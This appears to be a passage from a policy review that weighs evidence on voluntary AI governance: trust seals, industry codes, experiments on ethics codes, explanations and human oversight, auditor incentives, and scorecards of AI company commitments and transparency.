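Voluntary programmes also face adverse selection, where the companies keenest to join are the ones a buyer should worry about most. A vendor with a poor record may gain more from a badge than one that can point to a good record. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses this alongside the related problems of moral hazard, where companies join and then neglect the work, and free riding, where companies benefit from an industry's better reputation without contributing to it.

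Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, shows that a seal should raise a buyer's confidence only if trustworthy companies get it more often than untrustworthy ones. He tested this on two website privacy seals, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. He measured trustworthiness with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software signed up to websites to count the resulting junk email and installed their downloads to look for spyware.

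Among roughly half a million popular sites, SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of those without one. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and charged them up to $7,999 a year. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

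BBBOnLine investigated applicants more thoroughly, and only three of its 287 sites, about 1%, were untrustworthy. This fits the theory, but three sites are not much evidence. The advantage was not statistically significant, and among sites with forms or downloads the estimate showed a disadvantage. BBBOnLine's checks were also slow, and it later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

Edelman suggests that a worthless seal can survive because users are slow to learn. Good companies join early and give it a good reputation, which worse companies then exploit. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was rated untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. But he applied recent ratings to past members, so he could not tell whether a site had been better or worse when it joined.

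Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. A more important objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for spam and spyware, while TRUSTe's seal was about privacy policies. Edelman answers that users take such seals as a general sign of good conduct. TRUSTe said in reply to an earlier draft that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and that two of the four bad members Edelman had named were no longer in the programme. It also acknowledged that an accreditation programme like its own "will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy". TRUSTe had missed privacy violations too. In 2004 it cleared Gratis Internet, which New York's attorney general later accused of selling 7.2 million users' data against its own policy.

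Most sites with the seal were still fine, so seeing it gave users no reason to assume that a site was bad. But the seal did not provide the reassurance its members were paying for.

### Policies that do not affect daily work

A company can also adopt a policy, describe it accurately and carry on as before. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because society expects them, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. Following every such rule closely could interfere with the work, so organisations separate the formal structure from what staff do, a practice sociologists call decoupling.

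For example, a screening vendor might set up an ethics committee that meets every quarter and approves a fairness policy, while its engineers choose models by how well they predict missed rent. The vendor could truthfully tell customers that it has a committee and a policy. The deterrence formula does not help, because there is no falsehood to detect. This is a good reason to be wary of answers like those in the Hiroshima reports, which mostly confirmed that a policy existed.

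The American chemical industry provides a test of both adverse selection and decoupling. In 1989 its trade association responded to a collapse in public trust by launching Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Trust had collapsed after events such as the Bhopal disaster, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in India that killed thousands of people. Jennifer Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust. Member companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress each year. The programme did not require outside verification, and the association expelled no one for falling short.

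*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using emissions that factories had to report to the US government between 1987 and 1996. It covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and adjusted for each facility's size and type of production.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, but so were larger and better-known companies, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Joining was therefore not simply a sign of poor performance. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors, by about a twentieth of a standard deviation a year. In absolute terms, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by about two.

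King and Lenox found no sign that membership in Responsible Care led to faster improvement, as the programme had promised, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that it made members worse. When they controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would make them look dirtier at the start. Total emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised both its membership and its progress, even if the two were unrelated.

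### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, takes on the hope that AI principles could work as they have in medicine. Many AI frameworks resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, which are respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. He argues that medicine's principles work because of the institutions around them, and that AI development lacks four of these supports:

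- **A common aim.** Doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. A screening vendor's duties are to its shareholders and customers, and the rejected applicant is neither.
- **A professional history.** Medicine has built up detailed norms over centuries, often after terrible failures. AI developers come from many fields and may never see the people their systems harm.
- **Proven ways to turn principles into practice.** Hospitals have ethics committees and precedents for hard cases. Developers mostly have to decide for themselves what "fair" means, and people can reasonably disagree about it.
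- **Accountability.** A negligent doctor can lose the right to practise. A software engineer usually needs no licence, so expulsion from a professional body does not end a career.

Mittelstadt concludes that agreement on principles hides disagreement about what they require. A developer gives up nothing by signing a code without enforceable duties, and its reputation can improve at once. Adverse selection is most likely under these conditions. He recommends independent audits, binding accountability and licences for developers of high-risk systems, although he concedes that earlier proposals to license computing professionals had little success.

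The comparison with medicine is persuasive about what AI principles lack, but AI developers might still be able to acquire what is missing. Some of medicine's most important rules, such as the Nuremberg Code of 1947, came after its own principles had failed. Part of the argument is also out of date, because the EU now has a binding AI law. Even if principles cannot guarantee good conduct, they could still improve it.

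### The case for soft law

Soft law means rules that have no legal force but still influence behaviour. Its supporters usually argue first that it is quick to adopt. Six companies signed the Joint Commitment within months of the summer's hacking incidents, and few legislatures could have passed a detailed law in that time. But companies can sign quickly partly because they give up little.

A second argument is that companies learn from each other, which King and Lenox describe as something that could work without penalties. Members exchange methods at workshops, new norms change what managers consider acceptable, and chief executives of lagging companies are embarrassed in front of their peers. An earlier study of 16 facilities, which they cite, found that Responsible Care had the most influence on companies that already had some environmental programme. If AI principles work the same way,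 they will mostly influence vendors that are already conscientious and have little effect on those that applicants have most reason to fear.

The strongest evidence for soft law is that it can lead to binding rules. The 1973 privacy principles shaped a federal law the following year, and the OECD's version influenced many others. Mittelstadt accepts that AI principles would succeed if they led to clear legal duties towards users, but he warns that voluntary commitments give policymakers a reason not to regulate. American experience since 2023 partly supports this worry. The Biden administration called that year's company pledges a first step towards binding obligations, but three years later the next administration asked for another pledge.

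Voluntary programmes can also become stricter. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the chemical industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and on impartial compliance checks. The American nuclear industry's safety institute had both kinds of support. King and Lenox report that it twice passed its own assessments of members to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

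King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law already required factories to publish their emissions. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Tenant screening is probably one of them, since no comparable public record shows how often each vendor's score leads landlords to reject applicants, or which applicants they reject.

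## Experiments on ethics codes, explanations, human review and auditors

Where no public record like the chemical industry's exists, researchers can run experiments, assigning people to conditions at random and comparing what each group does. They have used such experiments to test several assumptions behind AI frameworks: that written principles change developers' decisions, that explanations and human review expose a system's mistakes, and that outside auditors report what they find.

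### Whether a code of ethics changes developers' decisions

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, says its code of ethics is meant to be a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code changes decisions among 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer and worked through 11 short dilemmas on subjects like collecting user data and being honest with customers. Each dilemma offered two courses of action and an "unsure" option. About half the participants learned that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture and saw a summary with a link to the full text. The rest learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

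The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that cut their emissions only during official tests. Of the professionals, 21 of the 49 with the code said they would write software to evade a test, as did 21 of the 56 without it.

With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The answers to the Volkswagen dilemma are compatible with the code having made professionals ten percentage points less willing to cheat, or twenty points more willing. The control group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general statement. Participants reported what they would do, and people under pressure from a manager may act differently. Several earlier experiments in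 other fields found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, while others found no effect.

McNamara and colleagues also had a more promising result that they had not planned to test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the real Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the software. The researchers did not randomly assign who knew about the scandal, so these students may simply have been more interested in such things. Still, a story about what happened to one company might influence developers more than a list of principles does. A vendor that offers staff training on the Blueprint as evidence of good conduct is relying on an effect that the researchers tested for and did not find.

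### Whether transparent models help people catch mistakes

The Blueprint asks for fully transparent models where the stakes are high. One reason to want such models is that people who can see how a model works should be better at noticing its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help.

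All participants saw the same apartments and, for nearly all of them, the same predictions. Some participants could see the model's formula, which added $350,000 for every bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. The main test of error detection was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it didn't account for how unusual that combination is.

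People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The reported statistics imply a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations among the 1,250 participants in the first experiment, and about 0.3 when the researchers repeated it with prices closer to the US average. Both effects are fairly small, but they are the opposite of what advocates of transparency would expect.

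For ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple formula were better at predicting the model's price. But they did not follow that price any more closely, and participants in general would have made smaller errors by copying it exactly.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the apartment itself. Two further experiments support this. In one, participants estimated every price before they knew a model existed, and those who later saw the formula were no worse at correcting the model than those who didn't. In the other, with 800 participants, some people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their corrections by about a third of a standard deviation, and among people who saw it, the formula no longer made a significant difference. A tenant-screening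 vendor could add a similar warning for applicants whose records are unlike those the model learned from, but would first need a reliable way to identify them.

The participants were members of the public using one simple model, so loan officers or doctors might behave differently. The experiments also give one reason to favour transparency, which is that the researchers knew which apartments would fool the model because they could read its formula. A transparent model may therefore be more useful to an auditor who has time to look for flaws than to a landlord who has many applications to get through.

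### Explanations written by language models

A large language model can explain a prediction in ordinary prose, which is easier to read than a formula but may also make a wrong answer more convincing. Two experiments from 2026 reached different results.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared people who saw only an AI's prediction with people who also saw a neutral or a persuasive explanation. The explanations led people to rely more on the AI, but on average did not meaningfully improve their accuracy or how well their confidence matched it. Persuasive explanations also made decision times longer and more variable. Fewer of the people who read them outperformed the AI, which is discouraging for human review, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated.

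*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a large benefit on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI alone was right 60% of the time.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| the AI's answer only | 48.5% |
| the answer and the AI's predicted probabilities | 47.0% |
| the answer and an explanation by a human expert | 55.5% |
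| the answer and an explanation by a language model | 72.5% |

People who read the language model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers but recovered from only 47.5% of its wrong ones. They were the only group to do better than the AI alone. The reported statistics imply a sample of only 80 to 90 people, so the true benefit could be much smaller.

The two experiments may have produced different results because their tasks differ. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. When a model predicts whether a tenant will miss a payment, the landlord has no comparable text to check the explanation against, and a fluent paragraph about the applicant's credit history may just sound reasonable. If this is right, explanations will help least with the kind of prediction that screening vendors sell.

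Neither result shows that the explanations were valid in the Blueprint's sense. An explanation can help someone solve a logic puzzle even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. The participants were also making decisions, whereas a rejected applicant is affected by one. She wants an explanation so that she can find and challenge an incorrect record, and she knows her own history far better than any of these participants knew their cases.

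### How people use risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score for the risk that a defendant released before trial will miss a court date or be arrested again. The judge makes the final decision. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) built a similar score and tested how 554 online participants used it. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated each defendant's risk. Some also saw the score, and everyone could earn a bonus for accuracy.

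The researchers scored each estimate from 0 to 1, with 1 for a confident prediction that turned out to be right. They also counted false positives, meaning defendants whose estimated risk was high but who did nothing wrong after release.

| Who made the estimates | Average rating | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
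| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the score helped people, but they would have done better by copying it. Only 23.7% of those who saw it outperformed it. The ratings are less impressive than they look, because answering 50% every time would have produced a rating of 0.75. About 30% of released defendants in the full data broke the terms of their release, so answering 30% every time would probably have produced a rating of about 0.79, roughly what people achieved when they saw the score.

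The more confident participants were, the worse they tended to do, and their opinions of the score's accuracy had no significant relationship with its actual accuracy on their cases. This is a serious problem for any policy that expects a reviewer to know when to overrule a system.

They also used the score differently depending on the defendant's race. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, it pulled participants' estimates upwards about 26% more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants chose a higher risk than the score in 30% of estimates about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Much of this seems to have come from double counting. Participants raised their estimates because of earlier arrests and convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants and were already included in the score. A landlord who sees a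 low score and then marks the applicant down again for an old eviction could make the same mistake.

Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* tested several ways of presenting a score in a larger experiment, with 1,156 people assessing defendants and 732 assessing loan applicants. Most versions improved accuracy compared with no score. The best in both settings asked people for their own estimate, then showed them the score and let them revise. Another version listed the facts that had raised or lowered the score. No version, including this one, enabled people to judge how reliable the score was. Racial bias persisted in every version of the defendant task, and the loan data did not record race.

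A more accurate prediction may not lead to a better decision. Green and Chen (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that many official decisions balance risk against other goals, and that a score could make officials give risk more weight at the expense of the others. A landlord who sees a precise score for the risk of missed rent but nothing about fairness might well do the same.

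All of these participants were members of the public. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues instead tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some received recommendations from an AI that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it. In later interviews, participants said that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Such reviewers might need clearer instructions about when to overrule a system as much as better information.

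### Green's argument against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green uses evidence of this kind to criticise human oversight policies in general, which assume that people can recognise and correct a bad recommendation. If people mostly cannot, the policies do not protect anyone from a flawed algorithm. Green argues that the policies also do harm, because the promise of oversight gives "a false sense of security". An agency can adopt an algorithm that it would otherwise have had to reject, and avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

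Green writes about governments, but companies can use human oversight in the same way. SafeRent's defence was that the landlord made the final decision. That argument would have moved responsibility from the vendor to a customer who allegedly could not see how the score worked.

The argument gives good reason not to accept a reviewer's presence as a safeguard, but weaker reason to do without reviewers. In the experiments on risk scores, people who saw a score did worse than the score alone but better than people without one, and removing the person would also remove the only one who could notice something outside the data. The studies also tested routine review, where someone glances at a recommendation before approving it, and not appeals. A tenant who appeals a refusal can show that she paid the debt behind an eviction filing, whereas participants in the defendant experiments learned little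 about each case that was not already used in the score. This research therefore leaves the Blueprint's fallback for people who contest a decision mostly untested.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers with more information can improve on an algorithm. At one American child welfare agency, staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Over four years, the gap between the rates at which they selected Black and white children was 9 percentage points, compared with 20 if they had followed the algorithm alone. The staff looked at each case as a whole and adjusted for things they knew the algorithm handled badly. This was an observational study, and a smaller gap does not prove that the individual decisions were more accurate. But these workers were experienced, knew the system's limitations and had more information than a short profile. A vendor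 that promises human review should be able to say whether the same is true of its reviewers.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

If a company's own reviewers are unreliable, hiring an outside auditor may not solve the problem. In most markets, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose the client by reporting bad news.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential must send the regulator a yearly audit. Working with the regulator, they enrolled 473 plants in a two-year trial. About half continued to hire their own auditors. The rest entered a new system with four changes:

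- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

Under the old system, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than a proper audit cost. Some auditors probably reported measurements they had not taken. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% were above it in repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

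The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. This suggests the improvement came from the auditors' incentives and not from the trial attracting more honest firms.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly among the dirtiest plants. The estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap a few extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The heaviest polluters had the most to fear from an honest audit, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

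The main lesson for AI is that auditors respond to who hires them and whether anyone checks their work. However, the trial tested the four changes together, so it does not show that changing who pays would be enough, and an AI scheme that copied only the central fund might not get the same results. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

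Other features of the trial would be hard to reproduce. Gujarat's regulations set numerical limits, and a second engineer can sample the same chimney a few days later. No regulation sets a comparable limit for the difference between two groups' tenant scores, so two honest auditors could reach different conclusions. Repeating an audit would also require the vendor to keep the exact model version the first auditor tested. A vendor that gets a bad report under a voluntary framework can leave the scheme, which a plant in Gujarat could not legally do. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

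### From laboratory tasks to deployed systems

Unlike the Gujarat trial, most of the experiments on explanations and human review did not take place in a working market, which limits what they can show about a system in use.

The main advantage of these experiments is that the researcher can give different people the same case and usually knows the right answer. Green and Chen could score every estimate because they used only defendants whom courts had released and whose later conduct was on record. They therefore had to leave out everyone the courts had detained. A study of tenant screening would have to leave out rejected applicants for the same reason.

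Laboratory participants also work quickly, have little at stake and never meet the people they assess. It is hard to predict even whether real decision-makers will rely on a system more or less than these participants do. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in every decision about pretrial release. Research reviewed by Green and Chen found that the score recommended release without a cash payment for 90% of defendants. The share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level. The online participants had given the score more weight than their own judgement, so a forecast based on their behaviour would have greatly overestimated the change in Kentucky.

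Mistakes may also be rarer at work than in an experiment. Participants in the first apartment experiment saw two unusual apartments among twelve. Someone who approves tenant scores all day might see hundreds of routine cases before a serious error, and could easily have stopped checking carefully by then. The laboratory results may therefore overstate how often reviewers catch mistakes.

Experiments can therefore refute a general assumption, such as that any reviewer will catch a system's errors, but they cannot measure how many errors a particular vendor's reviewers catch. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) sets out methods for measuring the effect of a recommendation when a person makes the final decision. A large property company could do this by hiding the score from its staff for a random sample of applications and comparing those decisions with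 the ones staff make when they see the score. Under the Blueprint, organisations should assess whether human involvement gives appropriate results, and a trial like this would give them figures to report.

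## What observers found when they checked

Outside the laboratory, most observers have compared what companies and government departments published with a framework's provisions. A few have examined products in use, for example by testing a vendor's accuracy claims on a hospital's patient records.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Sixteen companies signed the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration drew up in 2023. Eight joined the original seven that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, as the White House announced. Each company made essentially the same eight commitments:

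1. Have staff and outside experts try to make models misbehave before release (red-teaming).
2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them.
6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fall short and how people should use them.
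7. Research the risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Help to address society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. The researchers gathered evidence up to 31 December 2024 and left out press reports and leaks.

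The wording of the commitments often gave observers little basis for judging compliance. In the seventh, for example, companies commit to "empowering trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues decided that a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. The researchers did not count OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee as a trust and safety team.

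Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, which they call substantial, but two people assigning ones and zeros at random, in the proportions of the final scores, would agree about half the time. The whole team discussed the disagreements, and the paper gives a reason for every score, so a company can see what to dispute.

The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. The earlier group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues suspect its business practices already fitted the commitments better.

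| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

The top score is inflated because half the companies made no models that produce audio or images, and the researchers gave them full marks by default. The eight that did make such models averaged about 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

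The bottom score also depends on how the researchers scored commitments that did not apply to a company. The 17% average, with 11 companies at zero, includes a zero for Palantir. The paper's detailed results instead give Palantir full marks because it does not develop frontier models, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. In those results, seven of Palantir's 14 points come from commitments that did not apply to it. Leaving out those indicators would have lowered its score from 47% to 30%. The imaginary résumé-ranking vendor raised its score in a similar way, by marking criteria "not applicable", although the scorers here had nothing to gain.

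### Whether silence means non-compliance

A company that scored zero for protecting model weights may still have protected them. Companies had promised to publish information only under the public reporting commitment, and a company with excellent security might prefer not to describe it to potential thieves. Meta was giving away the weights of its flagship models at the time, so it had less to protect once a model was released.

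In other cases, a company published some information, but not enough. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and scored zero because nothing showed that the exercises covered misuse, risks to society and national security. Nvidia sold security services to its customers without clearly stating that it used them for its own models.

Still, a company's silence should count against it to some degree. At least one model developer met each of the three indicators on weights, so a company can evidently disclose something about its security without giving the details away. In Grossman's model of sellers and buyers, a buyer should assume the worst of a seller who could prove a claim and does not. That reasoning is weak for security, where an honest company has a good reason to keep quiet, but much stronger for public reporting. Only five of the 16 companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google,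 Meta and OpenAI) received credit for reporting their safety evaluations, which all 16 had said they would do for models within the scope of the commitments.

Even some of those zeros are open to dispute. Nvidia had published safety results but got no credit because they did not cover chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, and the September version only to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company that released no such model may not have broken its promise, even if it scored poorly for its flagship model.

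A score of 1 can also overstate a company's performance. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum on safety practices because they belonged to a consortium run by NIST. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers chose to credit a helpful step even when a company was also doing something that worked against it.

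Wang and colleagues disagreed with parts of several companies' published accounts of how they had met the commitments. Meta counted publishing information about its models as sharing information with other companies, but the researchers required more than public disclosure. Salesforce cited a programme that pays people for finding security flaws, but did not specify that it covered AI systems. Both disagreements were about what would satisfy the commitment, which the White House had never specified. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence is sufficient and require signatories to report on their progress, perhaps after six months.

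The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but companies have always had a commercial reason to do that.

### Whether federal departments followed the Blueprint

Federal departments should have been one of the Blueprint's more receptive audiences, since it set out the vision of the president they worked for. In October 2023, a year after it came out, Darren Lage, Riley Pruitt and Jason Ross Arnold of Virginia Commonwealth University began examining the public records of 15 departments for signs of a response. They report in *Who Followed the Blueprint?* that only five had mentioned it by name: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Twelve departments, including those five, had done work since its publication that fitted at least one of its principles. (A footnote lists only two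 exceptions, so the number may be 13.)

The researchers could not trace this work to the Blueprint, and much of it had other origins. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework three months after the Blueprint but had started on it in July 2021. Treasury appointed an official responsible for AI in December 2022 as part of its plan for complying with a 2020 executive order. The health department had issued a guide to trustworthy AI in 2021. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, about two months after the Blueprint, also gave departments a new reason to think about AI.

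Lage, Pruitt and Arnold conclude that the Blueprint's effect on departments seems to have been "limited to non-existent". Their evidence supports the weaker claim that it left little trace. A department must document its compliance with an executive order, but an official who borrows an idea from an advisory white paper has no reason to say so. So counting mentions probably understates the Blueprint's influence, and counting related work overstates it. The researchers acknowledge that a proper answer would need extensive interviews.

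The study also did not systematically review agencies outside the 15 departments. This gap matters because the Blueprint's plan for enforcement relied partly on such agencies. In April 2023, the Federal Trade Commission, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a joint statement with the Justice Department on enforcing the law against discrimination by automated systems. The statement fits the Blueprint well, but the study could not connect the two.

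### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Repeating a study with the same companies can at least reveal a trend. Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering the resources that went into a flagship model, the model itself and its use after release. One group of indicators measures whether a company discloses the top five sources of each kind of training data.

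Seven companies, including IBM, Google and OpenAI, wrote their own transparency reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The research team compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. It used AI agents to help find information and checked everything the agents retrieved by hand.

Companies scored an average of 41 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much AI developers disclose about their models. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing resources, how people used their models and the effects of that use. They often published evaluations, but without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them.

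The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so most of the progress appears to have disappeared in a year. Changes in method explain part of both the rise and the fall. In 2023 the researchers used only information that was already public. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average. For 2025 the team added companies and replaced many of the indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) states that the team raised the standard for several of them.

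New entrants do not account for the whole decline, because six companies in both editions also lost points. Their losses ranged from two points for Amazon to 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. Stricter indicators could still explain part of these losses. The clearest evidence is information that a company stopped disclosing. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

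Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a very high one. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may be because corporate customers ask more questions before they buy. However, a landlord buying tenant scores might not ask the same questions as an applicant would.

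The index measures disclosure, so a company can earn points by describing a poor practice clearly. Companies also scored considerably higher when they put in more effort, by writing their own reports and engaging more with the researchers. Klyman and a colleague, Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the study of the White House commitments, so the two projects share some judgements about what counts as good evidence. Klyman took a job at Google after the team had finalised the scores.

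### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, relies more on expert opinion. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and grouped it under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, though not every expert graded every domain. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across domains, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

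Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Cs. The two previous editions, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), allow a comparison over a year:

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
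| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

Small changes in these scores probably mean little. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C between the last two editions because its score fell by 0.03. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then more than halved. The company may have changed, but the swing could also come from the panel, which gained a member in 2026, or from the two new indicators. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

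One finding is more reliable because anyone can check it by comparing the companies' old and new policies. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Yet Anthropic's overall score barely moved and Meta's rose, so the overall scores alone would not have revealed these changes.

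The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Its grades therefore partly reflect how well a company describes itself. Where outside evidence existed, it sometimes gave a different impression of a company. Meta's written whistleblower policy scored reasonably well, but the institute noted that Meta was also enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism of the company. Meyer and Rowan described this kind of gap between policy and daily practice.

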